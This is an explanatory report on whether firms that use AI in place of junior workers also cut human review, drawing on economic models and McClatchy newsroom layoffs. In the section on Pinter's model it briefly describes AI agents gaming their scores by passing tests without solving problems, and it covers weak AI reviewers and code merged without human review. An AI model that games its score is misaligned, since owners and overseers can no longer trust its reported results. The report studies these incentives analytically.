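# Human review under cost pressure when AI replaces entry-level workers

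## What human review is and how it can shrink

Human review means that a person checks a piece of work before it reaches the public, or soon after. In most organizations that produce text, customer service or software, production staff draft the article, answer the customer or write the program, and a review layer then checks their work. The review layer includes editors, proofreaders, testers, code reviewers, quality analysts and content moderators.

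Generative AI, software that produces text, conversation and code on request, can now do much of the production work, and some firms use it in place of junior writers, support agents and programmers. Those firms must decide whether to keep paying people to check the output. They might well do so, since AI that drafts quickly and makes some mistakes gives reviewers more to check. But they may also cut review to save money. Whether firms do this is hard to test, because a firm can lose most of its human checking without dismissing any reviewers.

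### Who produces and who reviews

In publishing, a writer drafts an article and a copy editor checks its grammar, clarity, style and often its facts. Editors in general verify facts and approve the final version, according to *Editors*, an occupational guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Americans held about 105,000 editing jobs in 2025.

A call center works differently, because nobody can edit a phone call before the customer hears it. A quality analyst later listens to a recording and scores it against a list of questions, such as whether the support agent acknowledged the customer's concern. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that analysts typically hear less than 5 percent of calls. The scores affect agents' coaching, pay and promotion.

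Software has two kinds of reviewer. Testers run a program and report its defects, while code reviewers, who are usually programmers themselves, read a colleague's proposed change (a "pull request") before it joins the main body of code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts testers as a separate occupation. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists 187,600 of them in the United States in 2025, against about 1.72 million developers, or roughly one to nine. Code review has no occupational category because it is part of a developer's job, so employment statistics would not show a drop in the time spent on it. The median respondent at one large multinational software company spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code, according to a survey of 2,590 people in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues,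 2026).

### What reviewers do besides catching errors

Review also trains people. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, list mentoring junior programmers and spreading knowledge of a system's design among its purposes, alongside finding defects. Production work, in turn, trains future reviewers. Many editors, for example, start out as writers or reporters. The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models two kinds of work: execution, which produces a first version, and evaluation, which judges whether it is correct and fit for use. People learn to evaluate largely by executing, making mistakes and finding out what a correct result requires. In the model, a firm that stops hiring juniors therefore has as many experienced evaluators as before for years, until the juniors it didn't hire would have become senior. Gan notes that this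 prediction is untested. There are already signs that review is teaching less. Half of the developers whom Newman and colleagues asked agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, while 28 percent disagreed.

Reviewers are also responsible for what they approve, whether they are editors approving a story or programmers approving a code change. Holding that responsibility without real control is bad for the reviewer.

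Control here means the power to stop a release. A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person must approve, or can stop, what an AI system produces or does. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare required approval to a gate, since nothing goes out until the person acts, and the power to intervene to a switch, since everything goes out unless the person acts. They use "in the loop" only for the gate and call the person at the switch "on the loop." A call center's quality analyst has neither kind of control, because a low score can change later calls but not the one being scored. Some apparent gates also hold nothing back. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a gate that blocks execution from advisory review, in which the software can go ahead even after a reviewer records a rejection.

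Even a working gate does not guarantee careful review. A mandatory sign-off still counts as a gate under Baum and Laux's definition, however routine it becomes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

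Much of this checking is voluntary oversight, meaning human checking that no contract or law requires and that the organization can withdraw at will. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but no comparable rule ordinarily covers a newspaper's second read or a routine code review. Newman and colleagues give two examples of opposite policies in software, which the organizations could reverse at any time. Debian, a volunteer project that builds an operating system, requires human review of every change. StrongDM, a company that has AI agents build its software, tells those agents that humans must not review the code.

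### Five ways to lose human checking

The most direct way to shrink human review is to dismiss the reviewers. *Elimination of copy desks signals industry reprioritization* (Lyons, 2023) reports that the Texas Tribune, a news organization, laid off 11 people in August 2023, including its entire copy desk.

Human review can also shrink when reviewers keep their jobs but have more output to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of completed code changes per engineer using AI. Ten months later, output per engineer approached the target. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals with no comment.

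When reviewers can't check every item, a firm can have them check a sample. Call centers have always done this because reviewing every call would take too long. One US emergency call service manually reviews 3.32 percent of its calls, or 2,000 to 2,300 a month, at an average of 11.5 minutes each, according to *LogiDebrief* (2025). That takes about 400 hours a month, and reviewing every call would take about thirty times as long. A sample can still be careful if reviewers choose it by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in projects that let some changes through unreviewed, 69 percent of AI agents' changes to tests skipped review, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes.

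Human review can also shrink when a company leaves checking to the person who produced the work. A programmer who has an AI system write some code reads it over before submitting it, and the colleague who used to read it only glances at it or doesn't look at all. This is not purely a loss, since developers at the company that Newman and colleagues studied rated shifting review work to authors among the most helpful responses to the large increase in new code. But the same developers complained that some authors took too little care with AI-written changes before passing them on. Even when the author is diligent, self-checking lacks the independent view of a second reader.

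Last, a firm can replace the human reviewer with an AI reviewer, a system that checks output from people or other AI systems. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 code changes by AI agents. About 61 percent had no recorded review, 22.6 percent were reviewed only by other agents, and 15.9 percent had visible human participation. In call centers, an AI reviewer can score every call, where analysts heard one in twenty, so more calls are checked even as people check fewer. But when Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for a company in this business, changed details that should not affect a score, such as the call center agent's name or past ratings, the 18 models they tested reversed their verdicts in 5.4 to 13 percent of cases.

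A layoff report gives the number of jobs cut and the stated reason, so it would include the end of the Tribune's copy desk. But it would leave out cases where reviewers' workload doubled, where they checked a smaller sample, where a task moved from editors to writers, or where AI took over review and the human reviewers moved to other duties.

### A worked example of review intensity

Review intensity is human checking time per unit of output, and it can fall even when the number of reviewers stays the same. Suppose two editors each have 40 hours a week to check a combined 100 articles, or 48 minutes per article. If the publisher adopts AI and output rises to 1,000 articles a week, the same two editors have 4.8 minutes per article, a drop of 90 percent.

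Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the constraint in general form. If *V* is the number of items, *L* the time that one item needs at the required depth, and *C* the reviewers' available time, then proper review is possible only when

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

In the example, full review now requires 800 hours, but the editors still have only 80. They can skim everything, or read 100 articles properly and approve the other 900 unread. Review intensity averages 4.8 minutes per article either way. To restore the old standard, the publisher would need 20 editors. Software can reduce the shortfall. In Gan's version of the constraint, if automatic checks cover a fifth of the checking and the editors have time for a tenth of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent.

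The effect on readers depends on the detection rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose one article in ten contains an error and the editors, with 48 minutes per article, catch 80 percent of the errors. At 100 articles a week, they would miss two errors. At 1,000 articles, they would miss 20 at the same detection rate, or 60 if haste cut the rate to 40 percent. The publisher would not easily notice the drop in detection, because the number of errors its editors caught would have risen from 8 to 40 a week.

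However, time is an imperfect measure of care. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a model of scientific peer review, distinguishes review depth, which is how closely reviewers scrutinize the work, from verification load, which is the time they need to do it. An editor with a good fact-checking tool might do in 20 minutes what used to take 48, so review intensity would fall by more than half with no loss of depth.

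### What would count for and against the claim

Either of two findings would support the claim that firms cut review along with production. The first is that a firm cuts reviewers by at least the same proportion as production staff. The second is that review intensity falls, whatever happens to headcount. A publisher that goes from 50 writers and 10 editors to 25 writers and 5 editors meets the first test. If it keeps 8 editors instead, it doesn't meet that test. But if the remaining 25 writers and their AI tools produce twice as many articles in total as the original 50 writers did, each article gets 40 percent of the human checking time it used to, and the publisher meets the second test.

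A firm would be evidence against the claim if it kept or added reviewers, or if it caught as many errors by other means. Keeping reviewers is weak evidence by itself, as the two editors with 1,000 articles show, because reviewers' hours may not keep up with output. Showing that other means catch as many errors requires a detection rate, or something close to one, which firms seldom measure. He and colleagues found that the rate at which programmers undid completed changes stayed flat at their company even as human review declined, and so did later fixes. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out errors that nobody had yet noticed.

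Review rates can also recover. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of AI agents' changes merged without review fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent by February 2026, close to the 14 percent for human-written changes. So the 61 percent in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* may describe an early phase better than a settled habit. However, the recovery is only in how many changes have a recorded review, and a recorded review can be cursory.

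### Other reasons for the cuts

Reviewers may lose their jobs for reasons that have little to do with AI. In news, the most common alternative explanation is falling revenue. According to EMARKETER's *The Washington Post lays off 30% as AI erodes search traffic*, the Post cut roughly 30 percent of its newsroom in 2026 after sustained losses, declining subscriptions and a drop of nearly half in search traffic over three years. The Post's leaders attributed part of the lost traffic to generative AI, so AI may have contributed to the cuts without doing any journalist's work.

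Takeovers also make it hard to tell whether AI caused job cuts, because new owners often cut staff for their own reasons. According to Talking Biz News' *Quartz has laid off most of its editorial staff*, the business publication Quartz lost almost all its editorial team around its sale in 2025, and the union blamed both the sale and Quartz's earlier use of AI-written articles. That sequence of events doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the sale.

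Some firms are laying off workers because they hired too many during the pandemic. Others use AI as an excuse for layoffs, a practice called "AI washing." US employers cited AI in more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025 and tariffs in fewer than 8,000. Economists in HCAMag's *US firms accused of 'AI‑washing' job cuts* found that gap hard to believe. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Altman, who heads OpenAI and has little reason to play down AI, agrees that some companies blame it for unrelated layoffs. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research found little sign that AI had reduced employment in the occupations most exposed to it.

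These confounders make the headcount test especially unreliable. A newspaper that runs out of money may dismiss writers and editors in equal proportion without using any AI. Output helps to distinguish this case from replacement by AI. When a newspaper cuts back for lack of money, it closes sections and publishes less, so its remaining editors may spend as much time on each article as before. A newspaper that has replaced writers with AI publishes as much as before, or more, with fewer people to read it before publication.

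## What economic theory predicts about spending on review

Economic theory predicts that a firm using AI to produce cheap drafts may respond by spending either less or more on checking them, depending mainly on how often the drafts contain errors and how much of the resulting harm the firm has to pay for. The models below describe firms' incentives and are not evidence of how firms have behaved.

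### When review pays for itself

A firm is deciding whether to have someone review an item, such as an article or a code change, before release. The review costs *c*. The item has a chance *e* of containing a serious error, and the reviewer's detection rate is *d*. An error that gets out does total harm *L*. The firm bears a fraction *s* of that harm, the liability share, through lawsuits, lost customers or fines, and customers and others bear the rest.

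Without review, the firm can expect to lose *e* × *s* × *L* on each item. With review, it loses money only on the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected loss falls to *e* × (1 − *d*) × *s* × *L*, but it also pays *c*. Review therefore saves the firm money when

*c* < *e* × *d* × *s* × *L*.

Society gains from review whenever *c* is less than *e* × *d* × *L*. The liability share does not appear in this condition because harm to customers counts as much as harm to the firm.

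Suppose a review costs $20, reviewers catch 60 percent of serious errors, a released error does $2,000 of harm, and the firm pays for half of it. The value of reviewing one item then depends on the error rate:

| Error rate | Value to the firm | Value to society | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6 | $12 | Cut review |
| 2% | $12 | $24 | Cut review |
| 5% | $30 | $60 | Keep review |
| 8% | $48 | $96 | Keep review |

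The firm breaks even on review at an error rate of about 3.3 percent, and society does at about 1.7 percent. Between those two rates, the firm saves money by cutting reviews that are worth more to society than they cost.

AI can therefore weaken or strengthen the case for keeping editors. Suppose human writers make serious errors in 5 percent of articles. An AI error rate of 2 percent would give the publisher a reason to dismiss its editors, while a rate of 8 percent would give it more reason than before to keep them.

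Better drafts can still lead to more published errors if output grows. For example, a publisher might replace 100 human-written articles a week with 1,000 AI-written ones, reducing the error rate in drafts from 5 to 2 percent. If reviewers caught three of the five errors in the human drafts and nobody reviews the AI drafts, published errors rise from two to 20 a week.

The publisher could also review only some of its articles. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 carry an 8 percent risk, perhaps because they make medical or legal claims, and the other 800 carry a 0.5 percent risk. The average is still 2 percent. Review is worth $48 on each risky article and $3 on each of the rest, so a publisher that can tell them apart would review the 200 and release the 800 unread. It would then need twice as many editors as when it reviewed 100 human-written articles, even though they would read only a fifth of its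 output.

A firm can also choose how long each review takes. Suppose a quick skim costs $2 and catches 40 percent of errors. At a 5 percent error rate, the skim is worth $20 to the firm, so its net gain is $18, compared with $10 for the full review. The full review is slightly better for society, with a net value of $40 compared with $38 for the skim. A firm acting in its own interest may therefore keep a human sign-off on every item but cut most of the time spent on each review.

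The rule assumes that the firm knows its error rate and its reviewers' detection rate, and that correcting an error costs nothing. It leaves out what review teaches junior staff. It also counts only average losses, so it understates what a publisher would spend on review if a single libel suit could bankrupt it.

### Why review becomes a target

The rule does not depend on the cost of producing the draft. If a review was worth $30 when a person wrote the draft, it is still worth $30 when AI writes it, as long as the error rate is the same. But review is now a much larger share of the budget. A $20 review is 9 percent of the total cost when a person writes the draft for $200, and 91 percent when AI writes it for $2. A manager who had to halve the cost of an article could not previously have done it by cutting review, but now has to cut review because the draft accounts for only $2.

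The losses that review prevents are harder to see than its cost. At a 5 percent error rate, an unreviewed AI article costs the firm $2 to produce and an expected $50 in later losses, for a total of $52. A reviewed article costs $22 to produce and an expected $20 in losses, for a total of $42. Review therefore saves the firm an expected $10 per article, but the production budget shows only the increase from $2 to $22. The losses may turn up months later as a legal bill or canceled subscriptions, and nobody may connect them to the lack of review. A firm that charged each department for its own errors would be less likely to cut review for this reason.

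Competition can add to the pressure. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that weak liability will create a lemons market, in which buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, so the cheap unchecked work drives out the rest. In the example, a rival that pays for only a tenth of the harm from its errors has total costs of $12 per article without review and $26 with it. A careful publisher would struggle to compete with that rival on price.

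But the switch to AI also saves $198 per draft, so the publisher could double its spending on review and still produce each article for less than a fifth of what it used to cost.

### The argument that review gains value

When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that AI makes prediction cheaper and so raises the value of human judgment, including the ability to recognize a good result. A draft is worth little until someone decides that it is fit to use. As drafts multiply, the ability to make that decision becomes the scarce input, so firms should compete for good reviewers and pay them more.

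More recently, according to Catalini and colleagues, Agrawal and his coauthors modeled AI as a tool that replaces the effort and skill of carrying out a task but complements the judgment needed to see where improvement is possible. They conclude that as the tools improve, flexible human judgment becomes more valuable and full automation becomes less likely.

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, gives another reason to expect this. In the model, production takes several steps, and the value of the result depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the rest. The model implies that better AI makes careful human work more valuable. Suppose a report is worth $1,000 if AI and a person both do their parts correctly, and nothing otherwise. Raising the person's reliability from 80 to 90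 percent adds $60 if the AI is right 60 percent of the time, but $95 if the AI is right 95 percent of the time.

Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent of essential human oversight would limit total output. They build this limit into their model, where useful labor combines work that AI can do with human steering and checking. If the two have equal weight, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work can make an extra unit of human capacity about ten times as valuable.

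Whether this applies to review depends on what the reviewer does. In the O-ring example, the person does a separate task, such as interviewing a source, which becomes more valuable when the AI does its work well. A reviewer who corrects the AI's errors is a backup, so their work becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more reliable. When the error rate falls from 5 to 2 percent, the value of a review to the firm falls from $30 to $12. A firm that produces more drafts has more to check, but it gains less from checking each one as the drafts improve.

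The argument also concerns the value of review, which differs from spending on it. If reviewers become scarce, their pay rises, which raises the cost of each review. At $35 per review, the firm with a 5 percent error rate would stop buying reviews. A firm also has little reason to pay for valuable checking when most of the benefit goes to other people.

### What happens when the firm bears little of the harm

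Catalini and colleagues agree that checking is becoming the scarce input, but they expect many firms to respond by releasing unchecked work. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people, and equals

*w* × *t* / *h*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time before the true result becomes known, and *h* is the expert's experience. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. In the model, a long wait makes verification expensive even if the reading takes an hour, because the expert is responsible for the outcome the whole time.

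More experienced experts need less time per check, but each check may still cost more. For example, if wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much. If that expert takes half as long, each check costs 41 percent more.

A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker. It can afford to check the result when checking costs no more than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for checking. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions. Suppose AI costs less than a worker on 80 tasks out of 100, and firms can afford to have people check 50 of those. The verifiable share is 50 percent, and firms have an incentive to automate the other 30 tasks without checking them. If AI then becomes cheaper than a worker on 15 more tasks, all of them too expensive to check, the number of unchecked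 tasks rises to 45.

The verification budget depends on liability. In the model, the firm minimizes the total of what it spends on verification and what it pays for unchecked failures, so it adds to the budget until another dollar of checking saves only a dollar of liability. This is the same as the single-firm rule, except that the firm chooses how much to check instead of whether to check. When liability nears zero, checking saves the firm almost nothing, and the budget falls to the minimum feasible level. In the earlier example, with a 5 percent error rate, cutting the liability share from 50 to 5 percent reduces the value of a review from $30 to $3.

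The budget also rises with the amount of AI work the firm releases, whereas volume makes no difference in the single-firm rule. That rule concerns human review, which costs $20 for each article. A testing system or a record of past failures can cover every item, so a firm that releases more gets more out of the same investment. Growing firms may therefore spend more on verification while spending less on reviewers.

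In this account, liability is one reason firms check too little. Another is that checking produces tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use, and the firm that pays for the checking gets only a small part of that benefit.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to still hire expert reviewers where failures are expensive, as in health care, finance and defense, and to do without them where the harm is spread thinly across many people or the law is weakly enforced. Even firms that hire experts would have them check only samples, because AI output can grow much faster than the supply of experts. If this is right, review should last longer in industries where errors lead to large legal claims.

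AI reviewers can also displace human reviewers even when they catch fewer errors. Suppose an AI reviewer costs ten cents per item and catches 40 percent of errors, cutting the error rate from 5 to 3 percent before any human review. The value of adding a human review then falls from $30 to $18, which is less than the $20 it costs, so the firm drops its human reviewers. Now 3 percent of items go out with errors, up from 2 percent when humans did all the reviewing. If the AI reviewer caught more than 60 percent of errors, both the firm and its customers would gain from the switch. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. A firm could then record more checking while the quality of its work declined.

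The liability result is less settled than the rest of the model because Catalini and colleagues only sketch it and leave the full derivation for a later version of the paper. Their broader prediction also depends on their assumption that the cost to automate falls faster than the cost to verify. They expect that gap to widen partly because firms that automate junior work train fewer future experts. They recommend investing in better tools for checking, which could narrow the gap.

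### Why a contract may not protect review

A business customer could try to make up for weak liability by writing quality standards into its contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, show why this may not be enough. They ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a private contractor. They assume that no contract can specify everything that matters for quality. A contractor can save money by hiring cheaper guards, for instance, and make the prison less safe without breaching the contract.

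The contractor keeps the savings and ignores the loss of quality, so its incentive to cut costs is typically too strong. A public manager has a weaker incentive, because the government must approve the change and the manager gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a cut saves $20, takes $8 of effort to work out and lowers quality by $15. The contractor gains $12, but there is an overall loss of $3.

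Review is easy to cut because a client can require an editor to approve every article but can hardly specify how carefully the editor must think. The contractor can then supply an approval that took five minutes. A client can avoid this if it can measure the errors in the finished work and pay accordingly, but many errors are discovered late or not at all.

Private control also has an advantage in the model, because a contractor generally has a stronger incentive than a public employee to find ways to improve quality. The contractor can negotiate a higher price for the improvements. By the same reasoning, a company that could prove its articles had fewer errors might be able to charge for better editing.

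Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, before counting the effort of finding it. Cutting the $20 review at a 2 percent error rate violates this assumption, because it destroys $24 of value. They acknowledge that such cuts are possible but leave them out of their model for simplicity. They also assume that the government can see quality fall, even if it can't prove this in court. A client who never notices the missed errors is in a weaker position than that government.

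The model concerns services that people can't buy for themselves, from a provider that the government can't easily replace, so it applies to publishing or software only by analogy. Newspaper readers, by contrast, can cancel their subscriptions, which gives the publisher a reason to keep its editors if readers would notice a drop in quality.

### How firms could spend too much on checking

In the cases discussed so far, the firm checks too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) identifies a reason firms might check too much.

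Verification in Pinter's model is narrower than review, because nobody reads the output item by item. Each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent whose objective combines the firm's profit with a score. The agent can raise the score without doing useful work, for example by passing a test without solving the problem, and it diverts some of its capacity to doing so. Owners can pay for controls, such as hidden tests, that reduce this diversion by making the score harder to game.

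If one firm buys better controls, its AI agent does more useful work, the firm hires more people to work alongside it, and profit rises. The owner calculates this gain at the current wage. But when every firm does the same, they compete for a fixed number of workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which pushes the agents back toward gaming their scores. The controls achieve less than each owner expected, so together the owners buy too many. If the gaming does no harm outside the firm, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

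The answer can change if diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, such as a failure that spreads through software many firms use. Each firm ignores its own small contribution to that risk, so it has too little reason to verify. This effect opposes the wage effect, and either can be larger. Pinter therefore concludes that owners do not necessarily buy too little verification.

The result is clearer when firms move money from AI capacity to verification. Suppose all firms shift a small amount and keep their total spending the same. They have less AI capacity, but their agents divert less of it, so useful output does not change at first. Less diversion then lowers the risk of a common loss, which makes useful work more rewarding for the agents, and output rises too. People gain even in cases where adding verification without reducing capacity would have left them worse off.

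This result holds only if firms start from their most profitable mix of capacity and verification and their agents are diverting some capacity. The feedback from risk to further diversion must also be weak enough not to become self-reinforcing. If there is no common risk, the shift brings no gain.

Pinter's results differ from those of Catalini and colleagues largely because their models differ in who loses from bad AI work. In Pinter's model, an agent that games its score reduces its owner's output, so the owner has a reason to prevent it even without legal liability. In the single-firm rule, this corresponds to a high liability share. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the budget collapses when the firm keeps the revenue and other people bear nearly all the harm. Their core model also takes wages as given, which leaves out the effect behind Pinter's overspending result. When Pinter adds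 common risk, some harm falls on outsiders, and the argument that firms verify too little applies again.

The wage effect is probably small for a publisher or a call center. It depends on firms throughout the economy hiring more people as their AI becomes more useful, whereas a firm that replaces writers with AI is hiring fewer. It also depends on timing. In Pinter's model, the equivalent wage distortion in AI investment disappears when owners hire before the agents act.

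The result on moving money is more relevant to a firm that cuts checking to pay for more AI, since Pinter finds gains from moving a small amount the other way. But those gains come from controls that change how the AI behaves, and spending on editors who correct its work afterward might not produce them.

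## Case reports from news and publishing

Outsiders know more about AI and editing at newspapers than at most other businesses, because reporters cover their own industry closely and their unions publicize what they win and lose in contract talks. The fullest record concerns McClatchy, a chain of about 30 American newspapers that the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought out of bankruptcy in 2020. In 2026 McClatchy introduced an AI rewriting tool, agreed to a contract that requires human review of AI content, and then laid off reporters and editors.

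### Promises of human review at McClatchy

In mid-2025, McClatchy began negotiating over AI with the Pacific Northwest Newspaper Guild, a union that represents its journalists in Idaho and Washington State. The union complained, among other things, about lists that an AI tool compiled from reporters' published stories. Editors usually reviewed these lists, but the reporters typically didn't see them before publication, according to The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper. In June, the Idaho Statesman wrongly reported in one of these lists that a Boise brewery was closing. The Statesman had correctly reported four months earlier that the brewery would stay open, so a reporter who had covered the story could have caught the mistake. The brewery's co-owner says that sales have since fallen by 20 to 50 percent, depending on the month. If he is right about the cause, the brewery bore most of the harm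 from the newspaper's error. Theory predicts that a company will do too little review when others bear most of the harm from its errors.

The union proposed a contract that would require people to direct and review any content that generative AI created, adding that "no such content shall be published without such involvement." McClatchy returned the draft with that sentence crossed out, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (January 2026). The company also suggested inserting "substantially" before "created," so it may have wanted a narrower rule rather than none. A rule about "substantially created" content would cover an article that AI wrote outright, but perhaps not a reporter's article that AI had condensed.

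McClatchy already had internal AI policies, and the union did not object to everything in them. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Statesman and a union officer, complained to The Stranger that the company wanted to be able to change them at any time. The dispute was therefore largely about whether human review would remain voluntary. Managers at the New York Times took a similar position that spring. The paper's principles prohibit generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). But the managers were reluctant to put that rule in a union contract because they thought changing technology called for flexibility.

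At a March 17 staff meeting, McClatchy executives promoted a new "content scaling agent." The tool uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to turn published stories into summaries, video scripts and versions for particular audiences. TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'* describes one result, a 212-word summary of a Miami Herald story of nearly 1,100 words. Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, told staff at the meeting that the company needed more stories, but according to a page inside the tool, humans must review everything it produces before publication.

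In April, McClatchy reduced what it told readers about AI. An update to the tool ended the automatic AI disclaimer on one type of article, and the company removed its public AI guidelines from the Herald's website. Neither change proves that people were checking less. In May, McClatchy still described review by its journalists as part of its normal editing process.

The Sacramento Bee used an AI tool to rewrite its reporting on sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a member of Congress who later resigned. One sentence in the rewrite conflated the experiences of different women. Reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the rewrite and missed the mistake, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). Greg Farmer, an executive at McClatchy, which owns the Bee, said that the reporters had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor later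 changed a line because its attribution was unclear.

These reviewers knew the story well, so a lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. Columbia Journalism Review suggests workload may have been to blame, because reporters now had to check machine-written copy against their notes for errors they would not have made themselves. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* reports that several McClatchy journalists also said the tool had added to their work. McClatchy kept its human sign-off, but review shifted to production staff who had other jobs to do.

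Editors also do more than check for factual errors. A reporter at the Centre Daily Times, a McClatchy paper in Pennsylvania, had written that a military museum would stay closed for renovations until the following year. The tool turned this into an article for people looking for things to do on Memorial Day, telling them that the museum was still closed. A fact-checker would have had no reason to stop the article, but an editor might have questioned whether it was useful to readers.

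Kathy Vetter, another McClatchy executive, said at the March meeting that reporters' names would stay on the tool's articles unless their contracts let them withdraw their bylines, according to TheWrap. A reporter could therefore be blamed for an article they had no power to stop. Reporters at the Statesman also worried that they would lose page views, which their managers tracked, if they refused.

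### What the contract requires

Journalists at five McClatchy newspapers in Idaho and Washington went on strike for a day in May 2026, and their unions announced in late June that members had ratified a three-year contract. The contract bars McClatchy from publishing AI-generated material without human review, according to Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026). The company also can't discipline union members for a chatbot's mistakes. The unions therefore won much of what McClatchy had crossed out in January.

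Accounts of the contract differ on who must do the reviewing. Under the rule Salish Current describes, any person could do it, including a manager. The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026) describes a further rule that AI cannot do union members' work without direct oversight from union journalists. In Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026), Michael Lycklama, who chairs the Idaho union, describes a still broader protection, saying that members get to review any AI that touches their work.

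The reported terms set no minimum for the number of editors or the time spent per article. McClatchy could therefore comply with a quick approval, much as the contractor in Hart and colleagues' model can lower quality without breaching the contract. The contract also bars the company from using AI to replace staff or reduce their hours, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). But The Stand reports that this protection covers only employees the union represents, which often leaves out editors with management duties.

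In contract talks, the Seattle Times agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026). The union says this leaves copy editors and photographers unprotected. A newspaper with such an agreement could keep its human writers and still use AI to replace the people who check their work.

### Did McClatchy cut more editors than reporters?

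On September 10, 2026, McClatchy began laying off more than 90 unionized workers at 17 publications. That total understates the loss of reviewers because it excludes editors outside the union, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) points out in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*. It also excludes any cuts at the chain's 13 nonunion papers.

The Idaho Statesman offers the best comparison between reporters and editors. It lost 10 of its 18 reporters (56 percent) and three of its four editors (75 percent), according to Mills Rodrigo. Nine people remained. In *McClatchy lays off more than half of Idaho Statesman newsroom*, published the next day by the local public radio station, Luchetta and Oppie (2026) also counted 10 journalists and three editors among those laid off.

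Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* gives a different figure, 10 of 22 union members. The two accounts are consistent if the 10 were the reporters and the three editors were managers outside the union. The total of 22 may not be a count of union members, since it matches the whole newsroom of 18 reporters and four editors. The union had 19 members in May, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Statesman newsroom strikes against 'unfair wages,' 'AI slop'* (2026), while the regional totals that KNKX gave in July imply 21. If the union did have 22 members, it lost 45 percent of them, which is still a smaller share than among the editors.

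The Statesman therefore meets the headcount test, but only by one job. If McClatchy had laid off two of the four editors instead of three, it would have cut editors by 50 percent and reporters by 56 percent, and the Statesman would have failed. Newspaper editors also assign stories and manage people, so not all of the lost time was spent on checking.

The Statesman had 4.5 reporters for each editor before the layoffs and eight reporters with one editor afterward. Unless editors elsewhere in the chain took over some of the work, the time available to edit each reporter's stories fell by about 44 percent, and reviewing any AI articles would have cut it further.

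Other McClatchy papers give a mixed picture:

| Newspaper | Reporters and other journalists laid off | Editors or managers laid off |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho Statesman | 10 of 18 reporters | 3 of 4 editors |
| Lexington Herald-Leader | 10 reporters and 2 visual journalists | 1 editor |
| Bellingham Herald | 2 of 6 reporters | None; the senior editor stayed |
| Miami Herald | 20 union members | 5 managers |

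The Lexington Herald-Leader appears to have done the opposite, cutting reporters more deeply than editors. *McClatchy guts Lexington Herald-Leader newsroom, among nationwide layoffs* (WKYU, 2026) reports that it lost a majority of its reporters but only one editor. Its executive editor remained, so the paper had at least two editors before the layoffs and lost no more than half of them. *Bellingham Herald newsroom staff cut by a third* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Bellingham Herald kept its senior editor and four reporters, though one of the two reporters it lost also worked as an editor.

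In Miami, five of the 25 people laid off (20 percent) were managers. The 25 were about a quarter of the newsroom, which implies a staff of around 100. If about 20 of those 100 were managers, McClatchy cut managers and other staff at the same rate. If only 10 were managers, it cut half of them and 22 percent of everyone else. Without the number of managers before the layoffs, nobody can tell which group lost a larger share. Managers are also not the same group as reviewers, since union members may include copy editors.

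### Conflicting explanations for the layoffs

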